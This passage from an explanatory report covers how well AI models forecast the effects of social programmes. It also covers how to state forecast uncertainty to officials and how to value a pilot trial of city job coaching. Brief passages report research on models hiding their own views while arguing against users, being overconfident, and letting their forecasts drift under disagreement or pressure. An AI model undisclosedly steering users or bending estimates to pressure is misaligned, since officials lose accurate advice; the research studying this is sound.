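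The average of the other papers is a rather weak benchmark, since it uses a trial of nursing-home admissions to predict one on tax appeals. For a tougher comparison, Vivalt predicted each study in the earlier collection of development programmes from others that had tested the same kind of intervention on the same outcome. The typical error was 0.093 SD. Effects in that collection were larger, though, and after rescaling to allow for this, the mean squared error was 0.035, compared with 0.021 for Astra. Chance could plausibly explain that gap, so it isn't yet clear that a frontier model predicts better than a well-chosen reference class.

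Vivalt also told the models to work from a structured reference class, but this did not systematically improve their accuracy. The best reason for an adviser to write out the steps is that an official can check them. The official may know that one of the past trials took place during a hiring boom, or may think that halving is too harsh, and couldn't correct for either if given only the final forecast. The adviser could make a direct forecast first, work through the reference class separately, and explain any large difference between the two.

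### How well the models judged their own uncertainty

The range between a model's 10th and 90th percentiles is an 80% prediction interval, which should contain the reported effect about 80% of the time. For five of the six models, it did so between 74.7% and 82.9% of the time. For GPT-5.1, the oldest of the six, the figure was only 65.3%. Wider intervals tended to go with larger misses, so their width gave some indication of which effects were hard to predict. This makes the models' stated uncertainty more useful than that of the human forecasters described earlier, among whom the more confident were less accurate.

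If a funder picked the top tenth of effects by 90th percentile instead of by mean, between 21% and 40% of the choices would change, depending on the model. A programme with a modest mean and a wide interval could be a good candidate for a trial, because it might turn out to be excellent. But a high 90th percentile may only reflect a small, noisy study.

Forecasts of medical trials have been less reliable. Koyun (2026), in *Does Your Trial Simulator Know What the Drug Does?*, asked models to forecast the difference between treatment and control groups from the registered plans of hundreds of drug trials. The best model, Claude Sonnet 5, gave 90% intervals that contained the result only 70% of the time. Its intervals averaged 23 percentage points wide, roughly the width needed to cover the trials' sampling error alone, so the model seems to have left almost no room for uncertainty about the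 drug's effect. The economics forecasts may have been better partly because Vivalt explicitly asked for both kinds of uncertainty, although the models and the trials also differed.

Koyun also tested how much the forecasts depended on the treatment. Given the full plan, Sonnet's forecasts had 57% less squared error than guessing the average effect every time. When Koyun hid every mention of the treatment, they still had 46% less. Most of the model's apparent skill therefore came from other details, such as the disease, the outcome and the kind of control group. It did use the treatment to some extent, since swapping the two groups in the prompt reversed the sign of most forecasts. The hidden version also still contained some information about the treatment, because a smaller model could often guess the class of drug from the rest of the plan.

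Vivalt did not run a test of this kind, so some of the models' advantage over simple averages may come from general patterns in outcomes, for example that survey opinions change more easily than earnings. An adviser could try the same check on the city's question by replacing "job-search coaching" with "a new service" and seeing whether the forecast changes. If it barely changes, the forecast is a base rate for employment services. It may still be accurate, but it gives the city no reason to prefer coaching to some other service.

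### Limits of the economics test

Vivalt could use only a selected group of results. The models drafted 14,103 questions, but only about one in ten survived matching to a reported result, conversion to SD units and screening. The studies also had detailed public plans, and the models tended to forecast better when the plan was longer. Vivalt sees this as a reason for researchers to write fuller plans. It also means that an official who types two sentences about coaching into a chat window will probably get a worse forecast than the published averages suggest.

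Leakage is the other main worry, since a result may have reached a model's training data before the paper came out. Vivalt excluded papers whose findings had already appeared in places such as seminar abstracts or the press. Vivalt also removed up to half of the sample, starting with the papers each model had forecast best, and each model still beat the average of the remaining papers. A few leaked results are therefore unlikely to explain the whole advantage.

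Some plans included findings from an earlier pilot, which were legitimate clues. Excluding those studies raises Astra's mean squared error slightly, to 0.023, which is still lower than the 0.038 for the average of other papers.

The sample is also effectively smaller than 862 questions, because 594 of them come from two papers, on newspaper subscriptions in Brazil and nursing-home admissions. Vivalt gives each paper equal weight, which stops those two from dominating but means that Astra's score depends on 21 studies. The full collection includes two trials of help for jobseekers, one about motivation and one about online "buddies". Both came out too early to count in Astra's test, so its accuracy on the programmes most like coaching is unknown.

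### Forecasts from simulated people

Other researchers have models play the participants. The model reads a description of a person and a treatment, answers as that person would, and repeats this for many people with and without the treatment. The difference between the average answers is the forecast effect.

In a 2026 *Nature* study, Ashwini Ashokkumar and colleagues used GPT-4 to predict the effects found in 70 American survey experiments, which had involved almost 120,000 people. The predicted effects correlated strongly with the real ones, about as well as pooled human forecasts did. But the economist Steve Bickley points out in a commentary that the predicted effects were around twice as large as the real ones. Combining the model's predictions with human forecasts was more accurate than using either alone.

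A correlation shows whether forecasts put effects in the right order, and it stays the same if every forecast is doubled. Suppose a model predicts gains of 8, 5 and 2 points for three versions of coaching, and the true gains are 4, 2.5 and 1. The correlation is perfect, but a city that needs a gain of 3 points to break even would fund the first two versions when only the first is worth the money. Predictions like these can help the city choose which version to test, but it would have to correct their size before using them to decide whether to fund any.

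The correlations were weaker for a second set of 15 megastudies, though still comparable to those of pooled experts. *A guide to megastudies* (Duckworth and Milkman, 2022) defines a megastudy as a massive field experiment that tests many treatments at once in one large sample, with the same objectively measured outcome. Coaching is more like these experiments than like a survey, because the city cares whether people get jobs, not what they think of the service.

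Several studies have tested only whether models predict the direction of an effect. Chen, Hu and Lu (2025), in *Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models*, gave a GPT model the set-up of 276 published field experiments and three possible conclusions for each finding: the true one, its reverse and no relationship. The model chose correctly 78% of the time. It was right almost every time on 71% of the conclusions and wrong almost every time on 18%. Asking the model again would not reveal these mistakes, because it would give the same wrong answer. Experiments on ethnicity, social norms and ethical dilemmas were especially hard to predict.

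*The AI interviewer* cites a replication of 154 psychology experiments in which GPT-4 recovered 76% of the main effects but only 47% of the interactions, where one factor changes the effect of another. An adviser should therefore be warier of a forecast that compares coaching's effect on older and younger jobseekers than of a forecast of its overall effect. In *Using Language Models to Predict Group Experiment Results* (Zhu, Hu and colleagues, 2026), simulated groups discussing foreign policy matched the direction of the human effect in five of six comparisons. The researchers suggest using such simulations to find treatments worth testing, even when the simulations misjudge the size of the effect. Direction alone wouldn't answer the city's question, since the forecast already puts the chance that coaching helps at least a little at about four in five.

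### Realistic answers and wrong effects

Simulated people can also resemble real ones without showing how well an intervention will work. In *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*, Li and Ji (2026) used three small or old models (GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and Claude 3 Haiku) to simulate 59,508 real participants from 62 countries in an experiment with 11 ways of encouraging concern about the climate. The models predicted individual answers almost as accurately as simple regressions fitted to the human data, but their errors on the treatment effects were about twice as large, at around 9 percentage points compared with 4.

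Choosing the most realistic simulation could make forecasts less accurate. Li and Ji looked for the prompt that best reproduced the answers of people who had received no treatment, as a researcher would have to do before a trial. With that prompt, Claude's average error in predicting how much treatments changed people's actions rose from 8 points to 44.

The models were least accurate about actions in general, apparently because they inferred behaviour from attitudes. Belief in climate change was only weakly related to how much the human participants did about it, but the relationship was much stronger among the simulated people. A simulation of the city's jobseekers could go wrong in the same way: the simulated jobseekers might report that coaching had raised their confidence and then all find work, when real ones would feel more confident but still be unemployed.

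Batistoni, Beretta and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Participants for Real Interventions*, studied behaviour in more depth, using two completed field trials that had tried to raise COVID-19 vaccination, one in rural Ghana and one in Sweden. They ran four open models, both as released and after fine-tuning (further training on a small, specialized set of data), and GPT-4o without fine-tuning. The fine-tuning data came from related studies, from a pilot made up of 20% of the trial's own sample, or from both in turn. They checked the models' forecasts against official vaccination records.

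One of the Swedish treatments was a payment of 200 kronor, about $24, for getting vaccinated. Among the participants held back for testing, it raised vaccination by 4.7 percentage points. The models' forecasts of that effect, in percentage points, were:

| Model | As released | Trained on related studies | Trained on the pilot | Trained on both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.2 | 8.1 | 1.6 | 0.9 |
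| OLMo 2 32B | 0.5 | 45.1 | 1.6 | 0.9 |
| Qwen3 8B | 5.7 | 20.0 | 2.5 | 4.1 |
| Qwen3 32B | 8.4 | −5.0 | 2.8 | 3.2 |
| GPT-4o | 4.2 | – | – | – |

Models trained on related studies forecast effects of 45, 20, 8 and −5 points for the same payment. The wording of the treatment strongly affected most of their predictions, although the treatment had very little effect on what the real participants did. GPT-4o's forecast of 4.2 points was close to the actual effect, but the trial's results were public before OpenAI trained the model, so its training data may have included them.

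Training on the pilot removed the wild forecasts, mainly because the models copied the pilot's estimates. Across the five Swedish treatments, the models' typical error was between 2.3 and 3.0 points, compared with 1.7 for the pilot's own estimates and 2.3 for predicting that every treatment had no effect. In Ghana, the pilot was so noisy that it got the direction of the larger cash payment's effect wrong, and predicting no effect was more accurate than using the pilot's estimates. Some of the pilot-trained models were more accurate than both of these simple rules there, but only by a margin that chance could explain.

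### Why the two studies disagree

Vivalt and Batistoni and colleagues published within two weeks of each other and reached nearly opposite conclusions about whether models can forecast treatment effects. They disagree less than this suggests, because they tested different methods and models on very different numbers of studies.

Vivalt's models forecast the effect itself, so they could draw on anything they had learned about similar trials, including that most effects are small. A simulation doesn't use that knowledge directly. It predicts vaccination rates with and without the payment, then subtracts, so an error of a few points in either rate can obscure an effect of 4.7 points. Still, the success with survey experiments suggests that simulation can be useful when the treatment is text and the outcome is an answer to a question.

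The models also differed greatly in ability. Vivalt used frontier models at high reasoning settings, while the simulations of the vaccination trials used GPT-4o from 2024 and open models with at most 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Even among the models Vivalt used, the oldest was clearly the worst. A current frontier model might simulate the Swedish participants much better, but neither study tried this, and neither compared the two methods on the same trials. The failures of small models therefore don't show that AI can't forecast effects, nor do Astra's results support using a cheap simulation tool.

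The number of studies matters because a forecaster can be good on average and still look useless in a single trial. For a yes-or-no outcome with a rate between 20% and 80%, Astra's typical error of 0.053 SD is between 2.1 and 2.7 percentage points. Predicting no effect in Sweden gave an error of 2.3 percentage points. Two trials with a total of eight effects could hardly have shown that a forecaster as good as Astra was better than a rule that always predicts zero. Batistoni and colleagues make the same point about their own results, because sampling error alone could produce an error of up to 3.5 points in the Swedish trial. Vivalt could detect an advantage by averaging over dozens of studies, but the city is making only one decision about coaching.

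### What a good forecast leaves open

Suppose the city's adviser is as accurate as Astra. If 40% of jobseekers are in work, the standard deviation of the outcome is √(0.4 × 0.6) = 0.49, or 49 percentage points. Half of Astra's forecasts missed by more than 0.053 SD, which here would be about 2.6 points. Its average miss of 0.098 SD would be 4.8 points.

The city's forecast of 2.5 points is half a point below the break-even point. If it is 2.6 points too low, the true effect is 5.1 points and coaching is worth £4.2 million a year more than it costs. If it is 2.6 points too high, coaching does not raise employment and the city loses slightly more than the £6 million it spends. Either error would be ordinary for one of the best forecasters available.

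If coaching cost £1,500 a head, the break-even point would be 15 points, more than four standard deviations above the mean of the same forecast, and the adviser could recommend against coaching without a trial. At £300 a head, the adviser can't rule out either a bargain or a waste of money. Vivalt suggests concentrating research on interventions whose effects are hard for the models to predict, particularly where the answer could change a decision. The city's coaching programme fits that description.

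## Stating the uncertainty so that a decision-maker can use it

The adviser now has a forecast for job-search coaching. Employment after a year should rise by 2.5 percentage points, with a standard deviation of 3, and coaching needs a gain of 3 points to break even. The official who asked the question may read only one paragraph of the reply. A blueprint would leave the forecast out:

> The coaching programme should launch across the city in April. It should appoint a director and recruit experienced coaches, each with a caseload of 50. It should open an office in every district by September, and offer all 20,000 jobseekers a personal plan and interview practice. Coaching removes the barriers that keep people out of work, so the programme will pay for itself by moving them into jobs sooner.

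A hedge would admit the uncertainty but recommend nothing definite:

> Coaching can help some jobseekers, but only some studies have found benefits, and much depends on local conditions. The city should weigh the potential gains against the cost, consult stakeholders and consider the needs of different groups. Further research may be useful.

A usable reply needs only about 120 words:

> I don't recommend funding coaching for all 20,000 jobseekers yet. The best estimate is that it would raise employment after a year by 2.5 percentage points, and it needs to raise it by 3 to cover its cost. The true effect has an 80% chance of being between −1.3 and 6.3 points, and there is a 57% chance that coaching won't pay for itself. The evidence that coaching helps on average is moderate, because it comes from randomized trials but published results tend to be exaggerated. The evidence that it would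 work here is weak, because nobody has tested it in this city. This advice would change if a local trial showed a gain well above 3 points, or if you valued each extra person in work at over £12,000 instead of £10,000. I suggest first working out whether a pilot is worth its cost.

### Why the reply needs more than a best estimate

If the city had to decide today and could never learn more, it would need only the best estimate. With an expected gain of 2.5 points, the city would lose £1 million a year on average.

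The range matters because the city can learn more. If the forecast had the same mean but a standard deviation of only 0.2 points, coaching would have less than a 1% chance of paying for itself, and a trial would waste money. With a standard deviation of 3, the chance is 43%, so the city could be turning down a good programme.

The adviser should calculate that 43% from the forecast. A model's stated confidence in its recommendation is a poor substitute. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) tested 11 models on questions ranging from science trivia to logic puzzles. On average, the models gave their answers an 88% chance of being right, but only 79% were. They were most overconfident on hard questions. When they had to guess a person's age at death to within a year, they gave themselves a 34% chance of being right but were right only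 about 10% of the time. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and the five reasoning models were much better calibrated on the age questions overall, so current models may do better.

### Uncertainty about the effect, the place and the values

About a third of the variance in the forecast comes from uncertainty about how well coaching works on average, and more trials in other cities would reduce that uncertainty. The other two-thirds comes from local differences, and only evidence from the city itself can reduce that part. An official who reads only that "the evidence is uncertain" might commission another literature review, which would hardly help.

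The break-even point of 3 points depends on the city's judgement that an extra person in work is worth £10,000. At £6,000, coaching would have to raise employment by 5 points, and its chance of paying for itself would fall to 20%. At £20,000, the break-even point would be 1.5 points and the chance would be 63%. Even a perfect trial would not settle which value is right, but the adviser can give the value at which its advice changes, which is £12,000 (£300 ÷ 0.025). Councillors, whose decision this is, can then debate whether an extra person in work is worth that much without disputing the forecast.

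Models don't reliably separate the two. In tests by Pradhan and colleagues, 85% of the replies that argued against a user's position on a contested question did not disclose that the model had its own view. If the reply states the £10,000, an official can at least object to it.

### The demand for a single number

In *Policy Analysis with Incredible Certitude*, the economist Charles Manski (2011) criticises analysts who make exact predictions from assumptions they can't defend. His main case is the Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which estimates what bills before the US Congress would cost. In March 2010 the CBO predicted that President Obama's health reform and a companion bill would reduce federal deficits by $138 billion over ten years. The CBO expressed no uncertainty about that figure in its 25-page letter, and newspapers largely reported it as fact.

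However, the office gave only a "broad range" for the decade after that. Its director explained that people's health, their insurance and medical practice could change in ways that were very hard to predict. Manski points out that some of these changes could happen soon after the law passed. It therefore makes no sense to treat the forecast for the first ten years as certain.

Language models make the same kind of prediction on request. In *Administrative Law and AI's Overconfidence*, published in The Regulatory Review, the law professor Cary Coglianese describes asking ChatGPT whether the US Environmental Protection Agency should tighten its limit on ozone in the air. With a little more prompting, the model recommended lowering the limit from 70 parts per billion to exactly 60. Coglianese argues that a court would reject a rule based only on such an answer, because the agency must compare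 the consequences of the alternatives.

Manski argues that most ordinary people give sensible probabilities when researchers ask for them, and that there is no reason to think policymakers are less capable. He is answering the usual defence of single numbers, which is that officials insist on them. He repeats a story, perhaps apocryphal, in which an economist offers President Lyndon Johnson a range and Johnson replies, "Ranges are for cattle. Give me a number." In a column for VoxEU, he adds that a former director of the Congressional Budget Office expected Congress to be highly displeased if the office published ranges.

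A better defence is that a single number saves effort and gives people with different attitudes to risk a common starting point. Manski (2018), in *The Lure of Incredible Certitude*, accepts that this may have some appeal in limited settings. But he warns that officials who take a prediction to be accurate will see no reason to pay for research that could improve it. This is the main danger for the city, because the figure of 2.5 points leads to the right decision on whether to fund coaching today but doesn't show that a trial might be worthwhile.

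Manski suggests that the CBO publish a low and a high figure, such as the 10th and 90th percentiles, and keep a central one if it must. For coaching, the low, high and central figures would be −1.3, 6.3 and 2.5. Some officials will still want a plain yes or no. The European Food Safety Authority explains in *The principles and methods behind EFSA's Guidance on Uncertainty Analysis* that scientists can give an unqualified conclusion once decision-makers define how much certainty they require. If the city funds only programmes with at least an even chance of paying for themselves, the adviser can say no to coaching in the first line of its advice and put the numbers underneath.

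An adviser can also report too much uncertainty. *Dealing with uncertainties in environmental burden of disease assessment* warns that a long list of everything unknown won't necessarily help policymakers, and recommends picking out the uncertainties that matter most to the decision. For example, the reply can leave out the possibility that coaching will cost £310 a head instead of £300, because that would lower its chance of paying for itself by only about one percentage point.

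### How readers respond to uncertainty

Advisers may worry that admitting uncertainty will reduce readers' trust. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) reports four online experiments, with 4,249 people, that tested this. In the first, participants read a short text about British unemployment, tigers in India or global warming. Some saw only a figure, such as 1,484,000 unemployed people. Others also saw a range (1,413,000 to 1,555,000) or a sentence stating that the figure could be somewhat higher or lower.

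Expressing the uncertainty in a sentence reduced trust in the figure by 0.75 SD, while giving a range reduced it by 0.17 SD, which could have been chance. Across all four experiments, the reductions were 0.55 SD for the sentence and 0.15 SD for the range, and the range had almost no effect on trust in the people who produced the figure. In the experiment on migration, readers' attitudes to immigration made no difference to how they reacted to the uncertainty.

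The next test ran on the BBC News website, where 1,531 readers answered questions about a real article. Adding "between 3.7% and 4.1%" to an unemployment rate of 3.9% made the figure seem slightly less certain but did not detectably reduce trust. Adding only the word "estimated" had no clear effect on perceived certainty or trust. A vague reply such as the hedge above therefore seems to be the worst option, because it risks the reader's trust without telling them how large the uncertainty is.

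These statistics described the present, and most had narrow ranges. The range for coaching includes possible harm, and people may react differently to forecasts. *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust* cites a study in which people who saw a range for future COVID-19 deaths expressed less trust in scientists than people who saw a single number. But some loss of trust in the number itself may be appropriate if the reader had assumed it was exact.

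Readers can also trust a range but overlook how wide it is. When van der Bles and colleagues doubled the width of the range, readers did not see the figure as any more uncertain. Vivalt and Coville (2023), in *How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?*, looked for the same problem among 400 policymakers, aid-agency staff and researchers, recruited mainly through the World Bank and the Inter-American Development Bank. Participants assigned probabilities to the possible effects of a hypothetical programme on school enrolment. They then saw invented results that were better or worse than they had expected, with a narrow range, a wide range or no range, and revised their forecasts.

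Policymakers began with higher expectations than researchers and were more certain of them, despite knowing less about such programmes. Participants in general gave more weight to good news than to bad. Vivalt and Coville estimate that after reading six studies, a typical participant would expect a gain of 4.5 points when the evidence supported 4.1. The participant's 95% interval would be 2.2 points wide when it should be 3.2.

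The direct evidence that participants neglected the width of the range is weaker, because only one of the three main tests was statistically significant. They clearly responded to it in another part of the experiment, where Vivalt and Coville asked 308 participants to divide real money among cash transfers, school meals and further research. Those who saw wide ranges for cash transfers gave 8.4 percentage points less to the transfers and 5.7 points more to research. Officials may be more attentive to uncertainty when one of their options is to learn more, which is a good reason to mention the pilot in the same paragraph as the range.

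A follow-up with 877 online workers suggests that the format used to report precision matters too. Participants bid tokens for the results of studies that varied in precision. An ideal forecaster would have bid 39.8 tokens for the most precise study and 4.9 for the least precise. When participants saw the precision as a 95% confidence interval, their bids fell only from 22.4 to 17.4. When they saw it as a sample size, their bids fell from 25.9 to 14.6. They also bid more for a 99% interval than for a 95% interval that carried the same information.

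An adviser should therefore calculate what "−1.3 to 6.3" implies and state the 57% chance that coaching won't pay for itself, rather than leave the official to work it out. Neither group of researchers tested a sentence like that, but it at least spares the reader the step that people in these experiments found hard.

Whether the reply makes a recommendation also affects what people do. In *How does LLM use affect decision-making?* (2025), the Behavioural Insights Team gave 3,793 British and American adults a series of decisions, with or without an AI assistant. In one, a taxi driver takes the more reliable of two routes to the airport and is unlucky. The bad luck raised the share of people who would switch to the worse route by 32 percentage points without AI, but by only 10 points with the assistant's advice on screen. A version of the assistant that encouraged people to reflect, without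 giving them an answer, helped significantly less.

The assistant's advice could also do harm. Its reasoning about a choice between magazine subscriptions was muddled, and people who saw it fell for a marketing trick more often. Participants who used the AI were also more likely to drop out. Only 70% of those who saw its advice and 65% of those it asked to reflect finished, compared with 94% of those without AI. BIT did not vary the length of the replies or how confident they sounded, so the case for a 120-word reply rests on how little time officials have, not on evidence that short answers lead people to rely on AI more sensibly.

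### Labels for the strength of the evidence

A range doesn't show how good the evidence behind it is. Two poor studies can produce the same range as twenty good trials. *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* notes that official statistics often describe the strength of the evidence only in caveats, which readers may not read or understand. The sample reply instead puts "moderate" and "weak" next to the claims they describe.

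Policy Atlas' *Five lessons from building evidence-strength scoring into an AI policy tool* describes an attempt to automate such labels. Policy Atlas is an AI tool that finds and summarises evidence for policymakers. Its developers first had a language model give each document up to five stars. The ratings were inconsistent across document types, and users couldn't tell how the tool produced them.

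The developers then split the task between a model and a set of rules. The model now reads the title and abstract, assigns the document to a category and explains its choice to the user. Each category has a fixed base score, highest for systematic reviews and lowest for expert opinion, and simple rules take points off causal studies with small samples. To score a group of similar interventions, the tool takes the highest qualifying score and caps it if, for example, there is only one study. The developers checked the categories against 90 documents that people had labelled.

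This is easier to challenge than a star rating, because a user can see that the tool has mistaken an opinion piece for a trial. But the score mostly describes the type of study. A title and abstract may not reveal that half the participants dropped out, and the tool gives randomized trials the same score as weaker designs without random assignment. A large review that found no benefit would also score highly, so an official could mistake "strong evidence" for evidence that the programme works.

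A high score also doesn't mean that a result will hold in a new place. A systematic review of coaching trials might deserve the top score for the claim that coaching helps on average, but a low one for the claim that it will help in this city. Labels are therefore more useful on single claims than on whole programmes. The developers warn against dismissing low-scoring documents, since interviews with jobseekers may be the best evidence on why people stop attending.

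### When the minister has already decided

Suppose the official passes the advice on, and a minister replies that coaching will go ahead whatever the forecast. The chance that coaching pays for itself is still 43%, because the minister's decision is not evidence of how well it works, but a model may change its estimate anyway.

In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) asked models which of two latitudes was correct for a given city. They then told each model what another AI had answered and how often that AI was right, and let the model reconsider. The other AI was fictional, so the researchers could choose whether it agreed or disagreed. They hid the model's own first answer from it in only some cases.

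Most of the results come from Gemma 3 12B, a small open model. When it could see its first answer and got no advice, it never changed that answer, and its confidence was about 21 percentage points too high. When the advising AI disagreed, Gemma switched 39% of the time if its first answer was visible and 85% of the time if it was hidden. Disagreement lowered its confidence by at least twice as much as it should have, while agreement had roughly the right effect. With its first answer hidden, Gemma usually switched even when the adviser who disagreed was no better than a coin toss, unless it had been at least 77% confident.

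When Gemma could see its first answer, its stubbornness and its overreaction to contradiction largely cancelled out, leaving it slightly overconfident. It was underconfident overall only when that answer was hidden. GPT-4o also stuck to visible answers and overreacted to contradiction. Both models are old, and a question about latitudes is very different from a dispute with a minister. Still, an adviser could plausibly fail in either direction, by repeating "don't fund coaching" when that is no longer an option, or by deciding, when the minister objects, that coaching is more promising than it had thought.

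A good adviser would keep the forecast and change the recommendation. It could repeat that coaching has a 57% chance of not paying for itself, then advise on what is still undecided, such as which districts start first and what result would end the programme. It could also point out that money already spent is no reason to continue. In another of BIT's tasks, people had paid for a meeting room and then found a better one for free. Without AI, those who had paid a large fee were 29 percentage points more likely to keep the worse room than those who had paid a small deposit. With AI advice, the difference was 16 points. A minister who has made a public promise has more at stake, and may reasonably consider the political damage of backing out. The adviser should treat that damage as a question of the city's values and shouldn't let it alter the forecast.

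If the minister also offers real evidence, such as an agreement by local employers to interview everyone who completes the coaching, the adviser should revise its forecast. The official can check whether a revision is justified by comparing the reason for it with the adviser's first reply, which listed what would change the advice and did not include a minister's enthusiasm.

If the forecast has drifted upwards during a long argument, the official can ask for it again in a new conversation, supplying all the evidence but leaving out the minister's opinion and the adviser's earlier answers. Gemma's confidence was almost perfectly calibrated when the model was shown neither its own first answer nor anyone else's. If the new forecast is close to 2.5 points and the old one has reached 5, pressure during the argument probably raised the old forecast.

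## Choosing between adopting, piloting and declining

The sample reply to the city official ended by suggesting a calculation of whether a pilot is worth its cost. The city could fund coaching for all 20,000 jobseekers a year, turn it down, or run a randomized trial for a year and then decide. Assume the city is planning for five years and values a pound in the fifth year as much as a pound today.

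Adopting coaching now would lose an expected £1 million a year, or £5 million in total, while declining costs nothing. A trial would let the city adopt coaching only if the results were good.

### What a trial is worth

The value of information is how much better a decision is expected to turn out because of evidence gathered first. Azevedo, Mao and colleagues (2020), in *The A/B Testing Problem with Gaussian Priors*, derived a formula for it that applies when the forecast is a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve. They had firms in mind (an A/B test is a randomized trial of a change to a product), but the formula suits any yes-or-no programme. Adapted to the city, it needs these quantities:

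- *μ*, the mean of the forecast (2.5 points), and *s*, its standard deviation (3 points)
- *b*, the break-even effect (3 points)
- *e*, the trial's standard error, which is the standard deviation of its sampling error
- *V*, the value of one extra point of employment for a year (£2 million, or 200 people at £10,000 each)
- *T*, the number of years left after the trial (4).

With 2,000 people in each arm and about 40% of them in work, *e* is √(2 × 0.4 × 0.6 ÷ 2,000) = 0.0155, or 1.55 percentage points.

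Suppose the trial reports an effect of *r*. The adviser should combine this with the original forecast:

updated mean = *w* × *r* + (1 − *w*) × *μ*, where *w* = *s*² ÷ (*s*² + *e*²)

Here *w* is 9 ÷ (9 + 2.4) = 0.79, so the trial gets 79% of the weight. The city should adopt coaching if the updated mean is above 3 points, which happens when the gain measured in the trial is above 3.13 points.

Nobody knows *r* beforehand, but the adviser can say how far the trial is likely to move the mean. Seen from today, the updated mean has a normal distribution centred on *μ*, with a standard deviation of *k* = *s*√*w* = 2.67 points. When it lands above 3, the city adopts coaching and gains the excess. When it lands below, the city declines and loses nothing. Averaging over all possible results gives the expected gain in points per year:

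*G* = *k* × φ(*d*/*k*) − *d* × Φ(−*d*/*k*)

In this formula *d* is the distance between the forecast mean and break-even (0.5 points), φ is the height of the standard bell curve at a given point, and Φ is the area under the curve to the left of that point. For coaching, *G* is 2.67 × 0.392 − 0.5 × 0.426, or 0.83 points. The trial is worth *V* × *T* × *G*, about £6.7 million over the four years.

A simpler calculation also gives the £6.7 million. The trial has a 43% chance of leading the city to adopt coaching, and in those cases coaching is worth on average £3.9 million a year more than it costs, so the expected gain over four years is 43% × £3.9 million × 4.

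The trial would have a net cost of about £400,000, including £300,000 for evaluation. The other £100,000 is the expected net loss from coaching 2,000 people, which costs £600,000 and from which the city expects £500,000 of benefit. After these costs, the pilot is £6.3 million better than declining and £11.3 million better than adopting coaching now.

The trial's value also depends on how the city uses the result. Many evaluators would recommend adoption only if the gain were significantly above break-even, which here requires a result of at least 5.5 points. Under that rule the trial would be worth only £4.9 million, because the city would reject coaching too often. Azevedo and colleagues point out that there is no reason for the usual significance threshold to be the best one. Testing whether the effect differs from zero would give a cut-off of 3.04 points, which happens to be almost right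 here, but in a larger trial the cut-off would fall well below break-even.

Time matters too. Each further year that the city waits for results takes £1.7 million off the trial's value.

### How the forecast changes the advice

The trial is valuable because the forecast is both close to break-even and very uncertain. The same trial can be worth almost nothing with a different forecast:

| Forecast mean and SD (points) | Adopting now, per year | Value of the trial | Cost of the trial | Advice |
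|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 and 3 | −£1m | £6.7m | £0.4m | Pilot |
| 2.5 and 1 | −£1m | £0.42m | £0.4m | Decline or pilot |
| 6 and 1.5 | +£6m | £0.005m | £5.7m | Adopt |

In the second row the mean is the same, but the adviser is much surer of it. The trial would now rarely change the decision, and it only breaks even. Better AI forecasts should therefore reduce the need for trials. Vivalt asks what economists gain from research that barely changes what a model would have predicted.

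In the third row, the cost includes the benefit the city forgoes by waiting. During the trial year, 18,000 jobseekers would go without coaching expected to be worth £300 more per person than it costs, a loss of £5.4 million. Even perfect information about the effect would be worth only about £0.1 million over the next four years, because coaching has just a 2% chance of failing to break even. The adviser should therefore recommend adopting the coaching.

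With a standard deviation of 3 points, a pilot is better than adopting or declining for any forecast mean between about −0.4 and 4.7 points. With a standard deviation of 1, that range shrinks to between 2.5 and 3.3. If the city can start and stop the service cheaply, it could also coach everyone except 2,000 people chosen by lottery. Whenever the mean is above break-even, this gives the same evidence as the pilot but helps far more people in the meantime. The lottery option isn't much use if the city would have to hire hundreds of coaches and then dismiss them.

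Current models are still far from the second row. With trial noise removed, GPT-6 Astra's squared error in Vivalt's test corresponds to an error of about 6 points on the city's outcome, although much of that squared error comes from a few badly forecast papers. Most of the uncertainty about coaching also comes from local differences, which models have not yet been shown to predict.

An adviser that overstates its certainty would do more harm here than one that understates it. If it reports a standard deviation of 1 when the right figure is 3, the city may well skip a trial worth £6.3 million after costs. If it reports 3 when the right figure is 1, the city runs a trial it hardly needs and trusts the result too much, which costs about £0.2 million.

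### When the evidence is strong enough to stop

An official who doesn't trust the adviser's forecast can use the "A-value" (short for abstention value), which doesn't require one. Epanomeritakis and Viviano (2026) propose it in *When is the statistical evidence strong enough?* for use after a first trial, when the city could adopt the programme, reject it, or pay for another trial. The A-value is the break-even cost of further testing, so another trial is worthwhile only if it costs less.

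The method compares decision rules by their worst-case average regret instead of using a forecast. Regret is the gap in value between the action taken and the best action in hindsight. A rule's worst case is the true effect that would make its average regret largest, and the chosen rule is the one for which that largest regret is smallest. That rule is to adopt if the estimate is far enough above break-even, reject if it is far enough below, and test again if it is in between. The middle band narrows as the cost of testing rises. The A-value is the testing cost at which the estimate is exactly on the edge of the band.

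Two cash-transfer trials show how this differs from ordinary significance testing. The *p*-value was 0.38 in Kenya and 0.28 in Bangladesh, so the Kenyan estimate was somewhat less conclusive by the usual standard. (The *p*-value is the chance of a result at least this far from zero if the programme had no effect.) But the Bangladeshi trial was ten times less precise, so a wrong decision there could do much more damage. Its A-value was about $198,000, compared with $30,000 for the Kenyan trial.

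Epanomeritakis and Viviano calculated A-values for 42 cash-transfer programmes, assuming that each would go on to distribute $10 million and raise consumption for a year. The median was about $3,500, but a few large values pulled the mean up to about $310,000. If a follow-up trial cost $500,000, only three of the programmes would merit one.

The highest A-value, $6.8 million, belonged to a trial in Nepal whose standard error was nearly ten times its estimate. A comparison forecast built from all 42 programmes gave that trial just 0.3% of the weight, and Nepal dropped almost to the bottom of the list, because a second trial as noisy as the first would hardly ever change the decision. If the other programmes are a fair guide to Nepal, a city or charity that paid for the second trial would be wasting its money. The A-value is more useful when there are no comparable programmes.

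A-values mostly did better than the forecast-based method in a simulation, but the design favoured A-values. It treated each noisy estimate as the true effect, so the simulated effects varied far more than they would in a sensible forecast.

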